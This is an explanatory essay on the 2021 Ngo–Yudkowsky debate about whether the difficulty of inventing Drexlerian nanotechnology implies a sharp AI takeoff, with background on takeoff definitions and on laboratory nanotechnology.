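# Whether the difficulty of scientific invention implies a sharp takeoff when general AI arrives

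## How could the difficulty of invention bear on the arrival of general AI?

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can learn and do the full range of human intellectual work, including research in unfamiliar fields. Narrow AI lacks that range, even if it performs some tasks very well. Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI that far exceeds it and transforms the world. Researchers disagree about how abrupt takeoff would be, partly over the question of how hard scientific invention is. If some inventions require thinking that no narrow AI can do, the first AI capable of it might change a great deal at once, but it might also take much longer to build.

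In late 2021, Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI governance, had a chat discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. According to the transcript, published in February 2022, they discussed what it would take to invent nanotechnology. Ngo wrote that thinking about this made him more sympathetic to the argument that general AI will bring "a sharp discontinuity". In the same message, he wrote that it also made him expect general AI later, with more time beforehand to do interesting things with narrow AI. He guessed that these considerations counted more against the view of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, than against that of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

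Nanotechnology in this debate means machines that build things with atomic precision, as the engineer Eric Drexler proposed. It has little to do with today's nanomaterials. When Ngo asked what the finished invention would look like, Yudkowsky pointed to Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, corrected for whatever Drexler had failed to foresee. Ngo then suggested that a system like AlphaFold, the protein-structure program from the AI company DeepMind, does only a very small part of the work, since it cannot generate new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that AlphaFold also lacks the machinery to use them. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find clever ways to get more and more work out of narrow systems, such as training one system to make up for the simulations that another lacks. Yudkowsky answered that a civilisation with too few samples to train its AI cannot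 solve the problem by training an AI to produce samples.

Ngo typed this remark during a long afternoon of online chat. The series it appears in, which opens with an earlier exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky, reproduces several chat channels almost unedited. Ngo said which way his opinion had moved but gave no dates or probabilities. About fifteen minutes later, he said that walking through the steps of inventing nanotechnology did make Yudkowsky's position more compelling, but that he could not tell how much of this came from a general intuition that "intelligence is magic". So the remark carries little weight as a forecast. Its inference is more interesting because it joins two claims that people usually argue about separately.

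### What makes a takeoff sharp

A takeoff can be sharp because it is short or because it comes as a jump, meaning a gain far above the earlier trend. People usually measure a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate it equals. Thirty years' worth of improvement in one year is a large jump, while two years' worth barely counts as one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by length alone. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

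In 2018 Christiano proposed a different test, which much of the later debate uses. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling starts. Even in a slow takeoff, output would grow by about 19 per cent a year during the four-year doubling, and soon faster. That is about six times a growth rate of 3 per cent, at which output takes more than 23 years to double. The same ratio applies at other speeds, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

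AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, looked for past fast takeoffs in Christiano's sense, meaning periods in which world economic output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled within four times as many. It found two, though estimates for those millennia are sparse. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. Another such doubling most likely occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. No later period qualifies, including the Industrial Revolution, so a fast takeoff would have almost no precedent.

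Yudkowsky had a low opinion of the test. When he debated Christiano in September 2021, he was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, but he objected to the underlying picture of growth climbing through ever higher rates. He expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. He thought world output tends to stay on trend, partly because regulation keeps new technology out of much of the economy. If he is right about that, growth would remain steady until the end whether or not the underlying technology was improving smoothly.

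That last possibility does not depend on his pessimism. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an economy in which AI progresses gradually but accounts for a tiny share of output until it is close to transformative. The technology has taken off slowly and the economy fast. One commenter replied, in the discussion under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, that the test is easier to pass than it seems. Suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for human work and that its output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the run-up looks like this:

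| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The economy doubles in the fifth year. It almost doubles over the previous four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete that doubling, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. It is also continuous, because AI output never leaves its trend. Yet AI output grows from about one per cent of human output to three times human output in five years, and a finance ministry might notice nothing unusual in the first two.

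Tom Davidson built a model of takeoff from trends in computing power. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The post compares this takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

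The term "slow takeoff" can be misleading. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, partly because people hear "slow takeoff" and think of long timelines. Raemon had long taken the term to mean a takeoff that takes more calendar time, but weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less time than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, AI helps develop better AI from early on, whereas serious use of AI in AI development starts only near the end of a sharp one.

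Timelines are estimates of when general AI will exist. They are separate from takeoff, because the change that follows could be gentle or violent whether general AI comes soon or late. They also depend heavily on what a forecaster counts as general AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasts have been moving earlier since then, but a 69-year gap between two such similar definitions is a reason to be careful with the term. The report defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A system could meet that definition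 and still be unable to found a new science, in which case the argument from invention would not apply to its arrival.

### Three views

Yudkowsky holds the threshold view, that decisive abilities appear together once a system becomes generally intelligent. In his view, AI makes money at the margins before that point but changes the world little. The forum summary *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* likens the arrival of general AI to a phase change.

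Christiano expects a gradual takeoff, in which weaker but already valuable versions of any powerful AI come first, so change is continuous even if it becomes very fast. However, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The scaling view, which Yudkowsky attributed to Amodei, is that enlarging existing methods is enough to reach general AI. It doesn't specify whether the takeoff would be sharp or gradual, so someone can hold both it and the gradual view. Yudkowsky thought the two views seemed close.

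Ngo did not explain why his remark counted more against Amodei than against Christiano, but the reason is easy to infer. If invention requires something that present methods do not produce, then scaling up those methods will not be enough, and the scaling view is wrong. A sharp discontinuity would also count against Christiano, but a long period in which narrow AI becomes steadily more useful is roughly what he predicts.

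### From hard inventions to two conclusions

Ngo's reasoning went by quickly in the chat. Written out, it rests on four premises:

1. Some inventions, nanotechnology among them, need deep thought. This is Yudkowsky's term for forming new concepts and questions in unfamiliar territory; shallow thought recombines learned patterns.
2. Narrow AI cannot supply deep thought, even with human help.
3. General AI supplies it soon after arriving.
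4. An AI that can think deeply is further from present methods than people had supposed.

The phrase "even with human help" matters because some people can already think deeply some of the time. A laboratory where scientists form the concepts and narrow AI does everything else has both kinds of thought. If such laboratories can invent nanotechnology, they may do so before general AI exists, in which case nanotechnology will already be there when general AI arrives. Earlier the same afternoon, Ngo made the broader point that people will always be filling in whatever AI cannot do, which should smooth its impact. A jump follows only if the mixed teams fail, or are at least far slower than general AI would be.

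To invent Drexler's machines soon after arriving, general AI would have to improve quickly from ordinary human ability to well beyond that of the best research groups, whether through better thinking or through speed and numbers. Humans are generally intelligent and have not invented these machines, so an AI that only matched an ordinary person would not invent them either. Yudkowsky expected the improvement to be quick. He said it would be quite weird to spend a long time with AIs that could hold humanlike conversations and run their own corporations but were not much good at science. He conceded, however, that Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best, and that he now thought the range between a dull person and Einstein was somewhat wider than he once had. Improvement over a few years would still be fast by most standards, but it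 would mean that general AI could not invent such machines on the day it arrived.

The difficulty of invention does not determine when general AI will arrive. Even if invention requires deep thought that narrow AI can't reach and general AI would quickly bring, general AI could still arrive next year if larger models turn out to think deeply. There would then be a sharp takeoff without a long delay before it. Yudkowsky allowed for this possibility when he said that a system trained on scientific papers until it produced credible hypotheses about nanotechnology would probably no longer be shallow.

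The argument for a delay needs only the claim about distance from present methods, and how much that claim changes a person's forecast depends on what they believed before. Yudkowsky already thought that general AI would take more than enlarging existing systems, so the difficulty of nanotechnology gave him no reason to change his forecast. Ngo had apparently thought otherwise, or been less sure. A long delay can also happen without a sudden jump in capability. If general AI is decades away, people and narrow AI could develop nanotechnology in the meantime, and general AI would then add little to what the world could already do.

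The two conclusions can even work against each other, because a jump starts from the level narrow AI has reached, and a longer wait gives narrow AI more time to improve. Suppose that, on an invented scale, narrow AI starts at zero and gains two points a year, and general AI performs at 60 points whenever it arrives. If it arrives in year 10, narrow AI is at 20 points, and the gap of 40 points equals twenty years of progress at the old rate. If it arrives in year 20, the gap is 20 points, or ten years of progress. In general, if narrow AI gains *r* points a year and general AI arrives at level *G* after *T* years, the jump equals *G*/*r* − *T* years of progress. Each year of waiting therefore shortens the jump by a year, and in this example there is no jump if general AI arrives in year 30.

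One of two ways to keep both of Ngo's conclusions is to assume that narrow AI has a ceiling. If it can never get past 30 points, because everything above that needs deep thought, the gap stays at 30 points however long general AI takes to arrive. This argument depends heavily on the claim that narrow AI cannot do the work even with human help, because the gap can close if the ceiling rises even slowly.

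The other is that general AI may arrive stronger if it arrives later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post that reconstructs the strategy of the AI company OpenAI, gives a reason unrelated to invention. The world's supply of computing power may grow, perhaps in sudden steps, while the methods for using it lag behind. The first general AI would then have a large unused stock to expand into, known as a compute overhang. The post quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, giving this as one reason he and many of his colleagues thought a slow takeoff was more likely if general AI came early. On the invented scale, *G* would rise with *T*, and if *G* rose by more than two points a year, waiting would make the jump bigger.

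## Why might inventing nanotechnology need general intelligence?

Yudkowsky gave his case that nanotechnology needs deep thought in pieces, in answer to Ngo's questions, and deliberately withheld some of it. He believes that a correct account of what present AI lacks would help people build general AI, which he expects to kill everyone, so he was unwilling to publish one. He also saw no point in arguing from a false account.

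### Science as a set of blocks

Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky saw the returns to scientific work as heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of the work produces most of the progress. Yudkowsky replied that science requires some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one. In his view, returns look heavy-tailed because a project that lacks one kind of step makes no progress, however many of the others it has.

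This is why a large volume of research did not impress him. He said universities can hire trained people who write competent papers and still make little real progress, because the actual method of science passes from mentor to student in a few lineages, and more money can't create more of them. He gave no figures for this, and many working scientists would object. But it clarifies his view that a research system can have plenty of people taking shallow and medium steps and still lack people who take deep ones.

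Ngo asked him which steps inventing nanotechnology would take. Yudkowsky named these:

- throwing away the generalisations behind one's earlier answers, and even behind one's earlier questions;
- inventing new ways to represent a question;
- working out which questions to ask, and planning how to answer them;
- doing all this in unfamiliar fields, where simulating a billion training examples would cost too much.

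He hoped these answers would be useless to AI developers, and they are not much use to a critic either. Good scientists in every field discard old generalisations and look for better questions, so most of the list is not specific to building with atoms. The only item an outsider could try to measure is the resources needed to obtain examples.

Ngo then tried comparing nanotechnology with cars. A car has thousands of parts, each with its own job, and he suggested that people could build early engines without much grasp of the deep principles. If nanotechnology were like that, much of the work would be ordinary design, one part at a time. Yudkowsky replied that steam engines did not work until engineers had the mathematics of heat. He expected nanotechnology to need new equations or other new abstract concepts too.

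Ngo may have accepted the correction too quickly. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of English mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines in 1824. James Watt measured heat carefully in the 1760s, and his engines burned far less coal than Newcomen's. Better concepts greatly improved the steam engine, but the first version worked without them. Nanotechnology could still be different, because a mechanic can see a piston stick and file it down, but nobody can do that with a part made of a few hundred atoms.

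### AlphaFold and the shortage of examples

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that it does very little of the work needed to invent nanotechnology, even though proteins are tiny machines and predicting their shapes seems like a step towards it. AlphaFold's designers chose the question, and what would count as a good answer, before training began. The program then learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined by experiment. It answers that one question extremely well, but people still have to decide which molecular machine is worth building and recognise when shape is the wrong thing to predict.

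Ngo suggested getting around such limits by training a second AI to make up for the simulations that the first one lacks. Yudkowsky thought this was circular. Real tests of nanomachines are expensive, he said, simulating them would take far too much computation, and there are too few examples for current methods to learn from. An AI that generated realistic examples would first have to learn what they look like from the same scarce examples.

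Yudkowsky's argument about data is right if examples are the only source of information, but sometimes people already know the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go without any human games, because it could play against itself and the rules always determine who has won. Physicists also know the rules for atoms, but solving the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for more than a small number of particles takes too much computation. A network trained on careful calculations for small groups of atoms can estimate how larger groups behave, and chemists already use such networks. A second AI can therefore supply some of the missing data, though how much that would help depends partly on what happens in the laboratory. This makes Yudkowsky's argument about data weaker than he made it sound, but it doesn't affect his point about concepts, since someone still has to decide what to simulate.

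### A species barely able to do science

Ngo asked how much slower science would go if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. Yudkowsky doubted that science would get much further than it has today. He said he would have no right to be surprised if such a civilisation never built general AI.

This is less extreme than it sounds. Ngo was asking about a drop of two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points. On a bell curve, about one person in 740 scores above 145. If the average fell by 30 points, only about one in 3.5 million would. In a world of eight billion people, their number would fall from nearly 11 million to about 2,300. If the deep steps in science mostly come from people like these, almost everyone who can take them would be gone. But nobody can measure intelligence reliably that far from the average, and 2,300 people might still keep science moving very slowly.

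Ngo objected that Yudkowsky's view required a coincidence, which was that humans happen to be within 30 points of being unable to do any more science. Yudkowsky answered that humanity is "exactly the species that finds it barely possible to do science". If less intelligence were enough, he said, people would be having this conversation over an internet they had developed with less intelligence. The reasoning is that culture changes much faster than brains evolve, so the first species able to invent science will do so before it evolves much further, and will therefore be close to the minimum intelligence needed.

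Ngo replied that this makes humans a species barely capable of civilisation. He argued that people can improve a spear or a plough by tinkering, but nobody arrives at relativity that way. If farming set off rapid cultural change, humans should be close to the minimum for farming, and it is still a coincidence that they are also close to the minimum for modern science. Yudkowsky granted that the gap between being barely able to develop agriculture and barely able to develop computers seems quite narrow. He noted that people before agriculture were fewer and worse fed, and mentioned papers suggesting that natural selection had changed human thinking within the last few thousand years. He acknowledged that such changes favour a more gradual picture, because they leave more distance to cover on the way to a mind like that of the mathematician John von Neumann.

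He also answered that the abilities needed to invent aqueducts generalise very widely. If one ability covers both aqueducts and computers, there is no coincidence to explain. But then a somewhat less able civilisation that could build aqueducts should eventually invent computers too, and it is hard to see why losing 30 points might stop science for good. Ngo seems to have had the stronger argument here.

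Ngo also thought that specialised instincts could take a system a long way. He argued that features suited to football, art or music would help a creature beat von Neumann at them, and that evolution has put very little pressure on human brains to be good at science. In September 2021, he wrote about an imaginary species with only the general intelligence of chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. He claimed that it would be superhuman at research, even in new areas of science, much as chimpanzees can find their way around unfamiliar landscapes. He admitted that the thought experiment was strange. Yudkowsky found it hard to picture, and thought it assumed that training can make a system good at anything without giving it much general intelligence.

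The two also disagreed about how scientific discovery works. Ngo described one model in which scientists deliberately choose hypotheses and test them, and another in which they rely on flashes of insight that come from pattern-matching. Yudkowsky said the deliberate model was correct, because such flashes come to people who were already looking in sensible places. Ngo agreed that it probably fits human scientists better, but wondered whether this was only because evolution never prepared people for science. He contrasted this with sport, where people's bodies are well adapted and a coach can suggest what to practise, but players improve almost entirely through the practice itself.

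Practice needs feedback, however. A footballer takes thousands of shots and immediately sees where each one went. Over millions of years, the ancestors of chimpanzees died when their instincts were bad, and Ngo's imaginary species would need a comparable history in which good research was rewarded. A new science offers few trials, and their results come slowly, so there would be too few examples to develop specialised instincts, just as there would be too few to train AlphaFold's successors. Ngo's idea is more convincing for subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer easily.

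### Ngo's argument from the range of human ability

Yudkowsky had long held that the difference between a dull person and Einstein is small compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees. Ngo tried to use this against him. With its assumptions spelled out, his argument goes:

1. Before general AI exists, narrow AI will be better at scientific research than people of low ability.
2. Those people are nevertheless generally intelligent, in a way that chimpanzees are not.
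3. Their brains are very similar to those of the best scientists, so the range between the two is narrow.
4. It would be surprising if the limit of narrow AI happened to fall inside that narrow range.
5. Narrow AI that overtakes people of low ability will therefore probably overtake the best scientists as well, before general AI exists.

If this is right, general AI will have much less to add when it arrives. The debate's usual term for the bottom of the range was "village idiot", but Yudkowsky worried that it suggested someone who lacked particular abilities. Ngo offered to use a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence instead.

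Yudkowsky rejected the first step of this argument. He suspected that the limit of AI trained without much general intelligence lies below the whole human range. On this view, narrow AI never really overtakes anyone at research, so it doesn't stop oddly just short of Einstein. As Ngo said, this is a strong prediction. It would be wrong if a narrow system did real research better than a person of quite modest ability.

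Ngo and Yudkowsky used GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a test case. Ngo thought that with the right prompt it might say more interesting things about advanced science than a 10th-percentile person could. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was better read but shallower. He said that if the person were paid to spend a year rearranging sentences about economics with an editor, they would learn to write better nonsense than GPT-3, still without understanding any economics. He thought this skill had about as much to do with scientific talent as a calculator's perfect arithmetic does, or less.

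Ngo suggested an experiment in which people would study an economics textbook for a month and then answer simple questions, such as whether inflation rises when a government prints money. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks, so a fair comparison would give people a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation to imitate. Ngo then imagined a later model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether its arguments would be new, saying that a model that had read them somewhere could win such a debate with no ability to do science. Ngo doubted that most economics professors had come up with new arguments of that kind themselves.

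Any current chatbot would pass Ngo's textbook quiz, but Yudkowsky had already explained why passing it would not count. He also did not trust peer review to identify real science, so a well-reviewed paper from a narrow AI would not have settled their disagreement either. Ngo found this position reasonable but noticed that it made the disagreement hard to test.

Ngo's argument has a weakness that does not depend on GPT-3. He remarked that a 10th-percentile person is very unlikely to contribute to scientific progress. The bottom of his range is therefore close to zero discoveries, and an AI may surpass it while achieving almost nothing. Two very similar brains can produce very different results, especially if one missing block is enough to make a project fail. Narrow AI could therefore take years to get from the level of the 10th-percentile person to Einstein's.

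Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, raised a related doubt in the comments on Ngo's statement. She suggested that among a billion people whose brains vary at random, the best would be much better than the average. Ngo answered that humans can all interbreed, which limits how much their minds can differ. Barnes thought that random differences in how each brain develops might still produce a wide spread. If so, step 3 is also doubtful. Ngo's argument does force Yudkowsky to set a very low limit on what narrow AI can do, but it does not show that narrow AI will reach the level of the best scientists.

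### Can anyone recognise depth in advance?

All of this assumes that people can tell a deep task from a shallow one before machines have tried it, which Yudkowsky recognized is difficult. AI researchers have long complained that whatever a machine learns to do stops counting as AI. Yudkowsky thought a related point was valid, namely that the tasks AI masters surprisingly early are the ones that needed shallower thought than people had supposed. Many people expected Go to need much deeper thought than chess. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, probably did think more deeply than the chess computer Deep Blue, but not by as much as the writer Douglas Hofstadter had expected. Driving had looked well suited to machine learning, but the last 0.1 per cent of driving conditions proved difficult.

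Yudkowsky reached these verdicts after seeing the results. If every success shows that a task was shallow and every failure shows that it was deep, no result could disprove the claim that narrow AI cannot think deeply. The claim then can't help predict whether narrow AI could invent nanotechnology, which no machine has yet done. When Ngo asked Yudkowsky what he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about the abilities that would precede general AI, he could not think of anything in particular. He added that his model of the future was not supposed to produce such predictions.

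In his first conversation with Ngo, on 5 September 2021, he did agree to one possible test, saying that a system which has merely memorised patterns should fail on examples slightly outside its training data. He started to give the example of a model that could multiply 27 by 18 but could not find the area of a 27-metre by 18-metre rectangle, then conceded mid-sentence that OpenAI's programming model Codex had shown these two abilities to be very close together. The test is still good, and researchers can run it before a system attempts any science. But it tests a system rather than a task, and systems can fail at any distance from their training data, so it is as likely to reveal degrees of depth as a sharp divide.

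The same conversation produced a more useful standard when the two discussed why science should be harder for AI than proving theorems. A computer can check a proof, whereas people have to judge a scientific result. Science also requires hypotheses about the real world, and often experiments to distinguish between them. Anyone can look for these features in advance, and they imply that AI will master mathematics before nanotechnology. Yudkowsky committed himself to that order in his comments on Ngo's statement. He was comfortable with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, "before the world ends", but not with one designing nanomachinery that factories made by proteins could build.

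So depth is a meaningful idea. However, Ngo made much the same guess about mathematics. He said that it was like Go and that machines could therefore do it shallowly, although he saw no sharp divide between shallow and deep. If machines do master mathematics first, that will fit both their views.

How hard it is to get examples may be the best guide to what Yudkowsky was describing. It fits his two awkward cases, though this is easy to say in hindsight: a Go program can generate as many games as it needs, while dangerous road conditions are rare and hard to reproduce. But if depth mostly means a shortage of examples that are easy to get, it depends on the learning method as well as the task. Methods that learn from fewer examples would make deeper tasks feasible, perhaps a few at a time.

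That would fit Ngo's view that there is a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. To memorise ever more patterns, he argued, a system has to understand them more abstractly and infer some parts from others, and so it gradually builds a model of the world. He admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared. Yudkowsky agreed that memorising more patterns requires more abstraction, but he denied that this would take GPT-like systems to human depth, since earlier designs had also struggled with deeper patterns.

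Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the debate for a newsletter, also expected the heuristics inside AI systems to become less shallow gradually. In a November 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Shah identified this as one of their differences, since he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change in kind. The published log of that discussion includes a public comment by Ngo, made after one of his own debates with Yudkowsky, saying that he had asked for new predictions to distinguish "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors". Ngo was asking about consequentialism, Yudkowsky's idea of a mind that plans by working out the results of its actions, but the same complaint applies to depth.

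Even Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, thought the usefulness of "deep generality" as a concept was still open to argument. At the end of Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo, which Soares moderated, he wrote that he saw two big points of dispute. One was whether deep generality is a good concept, and the other was how easily politics or harmless AI could end the danger. On the first, he wanted to know whether deep generality quickly turns AI systems from harmless to dangerous, and whether the systems people build would acquire it in time to matter.

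Yudkowsky could imagine being wrong that inventing nanotechnology needs general intelligence. Perhaps a shallow mind could be a skilful scientist by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. That is 600,000 shallow thoughts for each deep one, and computers are good at trading depth for quantity. He could not rule this out completely, but it would surprise him.

### People could supply the concepts

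Scientists already have the deep blocks, and narrow AI makes many of the others easy to supply, so a team of both might have all of them. Yudkowsky's account of why narrow AI could not invent nanotechnology alone therefore gives some reason to think that people using narrow AI could.

Ngo explained the sudden rise of human culture in a similar way. He said our ancestors had no other intelligent species to learn culture from, and that humans would have developed more gradually if they had. AI systems, by contrast, are developing among people who already have science.

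Yudkowsky expected such teams to achieve only "marginally new things", which depend on a machine doing one task that people do much worse or cannot do at all. Investors would build businesses around that task, take the profits and try nothing more ambitious. This is mostly a claim about motives, and he admitted he found it hard to understand why rich people behave this way. Even if he is right about nearly all investors, a single determined laboratory or government could still attempt more.

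He made a better argument to Shah, in a discussion of whether narrow AI could help with AI safety research. He said that if help with literature reviews were enough to save the world, people should already be spending at least $50 million on them. The same reasoning applies to nanotechnology. If inventing it took only more shallow work, a rich country could hire thousands of people to do that work now.

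But narrow AI can also do work that people could not do on any budget. DeepMind has published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could determine by experiment. Shah also suggested a more ambitious use than literature reviews, in which an AI could examine the inside of another AI and give its parts names that people understand, so that researchers could work out how the whole system functions. The AI would do a huge amount of detailed work, and people would do the thinking that followed. Yudkowsky had considered similar ideas and did not expect them to be enough, because people who discovered a dangerous AI this way would still not know how to fix it. That problem is specific to AI safety, since a chemist who learns why a molecular part fails can try a different one.

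A more serious limit on mixed teams is that narrow AI does not speed up the human part of the work. Suppose people working alone would need 50 years to invent nanotechnology, and deep steps would take 10 of those years. If narrow AI eliminated all the other work, the invention would still take 10 years. If general AI arrived in year 5, the hardest half of the thinking would remain, and the AI could finish it suddenly. If it arrived in year 15, nanotechnology would already exist.

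## How much of nanotechnology's difficulty is thinking, and how much is experiment?

The 50-year example above assumes that narrow AI can make everything except the deep steps instantaneous. But laboratory work takes time, because researchers have to build instruments, wait for results and repeat experiments that went wrong. An AI that thought much faster than people would still have to wait for experiments. Whether general AI could invent nanotechnology soon after arriving therefore depends on how much of the difficulty is thinking and how much is experiment.

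### What Drexler proposed

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing reactive substances in a liquid or gas and letting them collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and press them together, so that bonds formed only where the designer wanted them. Researchers call this mechanosynthesis. By repeating it, a machine could build solid objects, including parts for more machines, a few atoms at a time.

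In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) expected the first such machines to be made of proteins. He argued that once chemists could design new proteins, they could build molecular machinery that positions other reactive molecules. According to Kurzweil, in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Drexler combined two older ideas, the physicist Richard Feynman's suggestion of building with atoms and von Neumann's robot that builds a copy of itself from loose parts. Drexler gave his full technical account in *Nanosystems* (1992), which starts from basic physics, such as how far a tiny part strays from its intended position, and works up to whole factories.

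In Drexler's factory, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe it in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, each device does one job and cannot copy itself, but together the devices can make every part of another factory. Drexler wanted the factory to turn small organic molecules into about a kilogram of product in about an hour. He also sketched a much smaller assembler, with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, that would fit into a cube 100 nanometres wide. According to Freitas and Merkle, he would accept at most one error per 100 million operations from this assembler.

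The error rate has to be very low because a machine this small has few atoms to spare. If placing each of the 20 million atoms takes one operation, an error rate of one in 100 million means an average of 0.2 mistakes per assembler, and about four in five assemblers would have none. In bacteria, the ribosome, which links amino acids into proteins, gets about one amino acid in 2,000 wrong, according to Freitas and Merkle. At that rate, the small assembler would contain about 10,000 mistakes.

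Speed is a problem too. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* points out that a machine placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make one gram. Drexler's factory therefore needs enormous numbers of machines working at once, and the only practical way to get them is for machines to build more machines.

### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could never work. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, he wrote, so controlling it would take many tiny manipulators, and they would not all fit in a space a nanometre wide. He called this the problem of fat fingers. He also thought the fingers would be sticky, because manipulators are made of atoms too, and an atom would often bond to the manipulator and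 stay stuck.

Drexler and several colleagues replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. His tools would carry a reactive fragment of a molecule to the right place on a surface. Enzymes and ribosomes already position molecules without fingers.

The two men argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley said that enzymes and ribosomes need water, which limits what they can make. No living thing makes steel or a silicon crystal. He asked Drexler what chemistry he would use without water. Drexler answered that rigid machines could guide molecules together without any liquid. Smalley did not believe that anyone could control a reaction just by pushing two molecules together.

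Smalley did not show that mechanosynthesis is impossible. In 1999, researchers at Cornell used the tip of a microscope to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom. But that is far simpler than building a gear, and later simulations by Drexler's own supporters found that tools can indeed stick to each other.

### What laboratories can build

The Cornell group used a scanning probe microscope, which has a needle that ends in only a few atoms. In 1990, IBM researchers used one to slide 35 xenon atoms into the shape of the company's initials. titotal (2023), a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, reports in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* that in 2003 a team moved selected silicon atoms using mechanical force alone. The Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular nanotechnology, describes a working transistor that researchers in Australia and the United States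 made by placing one phosphorus atom between tiny wires.

The largest structures are still flat, and building them is slow. In 2016, a group in Delft stored about 8,000 bits in the positions of missing chlorine atoms on a copper surface. Writing a block of 64 bits took about ten minutes, or roughly nine seconds a bit. At that rate per atom, a single needle would take nearly six years to place 20 million atoms, even if it never made a mistake.

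Picking an atom up and putting it down is harder than sliding it. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. In 2025, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, reported that molecules fixed to a silicon surface could repeatedly pull single hydrogen atoms off a probe. Removing hydrogen is one of the steps that Drexler's supporters would need, because it leaves a place where a new atom can bond.

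DNA and proteins can assemble many structures at once, but with errors. In 2006, Paul Rothemund folded long strands of DNA into flat shapes about 100 nanometres wide, using short strands to hold the folds in place. Billions of copies can form together in a test tube within hours, and other groups have since made boxes and simple moving devices. But the short strands often fail to attach. In 2018, a German group checked individual strands and found 95 per cent in place at the centre of a structure but only 48 per cent at its edges.

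Chemists at the University of Manchester have come closer to Drexler's picture of an arm moving parts around. In 2016 they reported a molecular arm that picks up a small molecule, swings it about two nanometres and releases it. Between 79 and 85 per cent of the molecules arrived in each direction. But changes in the surrounding chemicals drive the arm, and each movement is a separate laboratory step.

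Biologists can also design proteins that do not exist in nature, as Drexler hoped in 1981. In 2022, researchers at the University of Washington made protein rings that fit around protein axles, but the parts turned at random because nothing drove them. Nobody has yet used a designed protein to build a tool that could assemble diamond.

### Why better thinking helps only partly

Nanotechnology could be hard for several reasons, and inventors would need a different remedy for each:

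- **Missing theory.** Nobody may have thought of a good way to make a tool release the atom it carries.
- **Costly computation.** Accurate simulations of a design may need too much computing power.
- **Slow experiments and tools.** Researchers have to prepare surfaces, sharpen needles, order parts and find out why the last attempt failed.

A better thinker could supply missing theory and find more efficient ways to calculate. But a vacuum chamber would take just as long to pump down, so the thinker could save laboratory time only by making an experiment unnecessary or finding a quicker way to do it.

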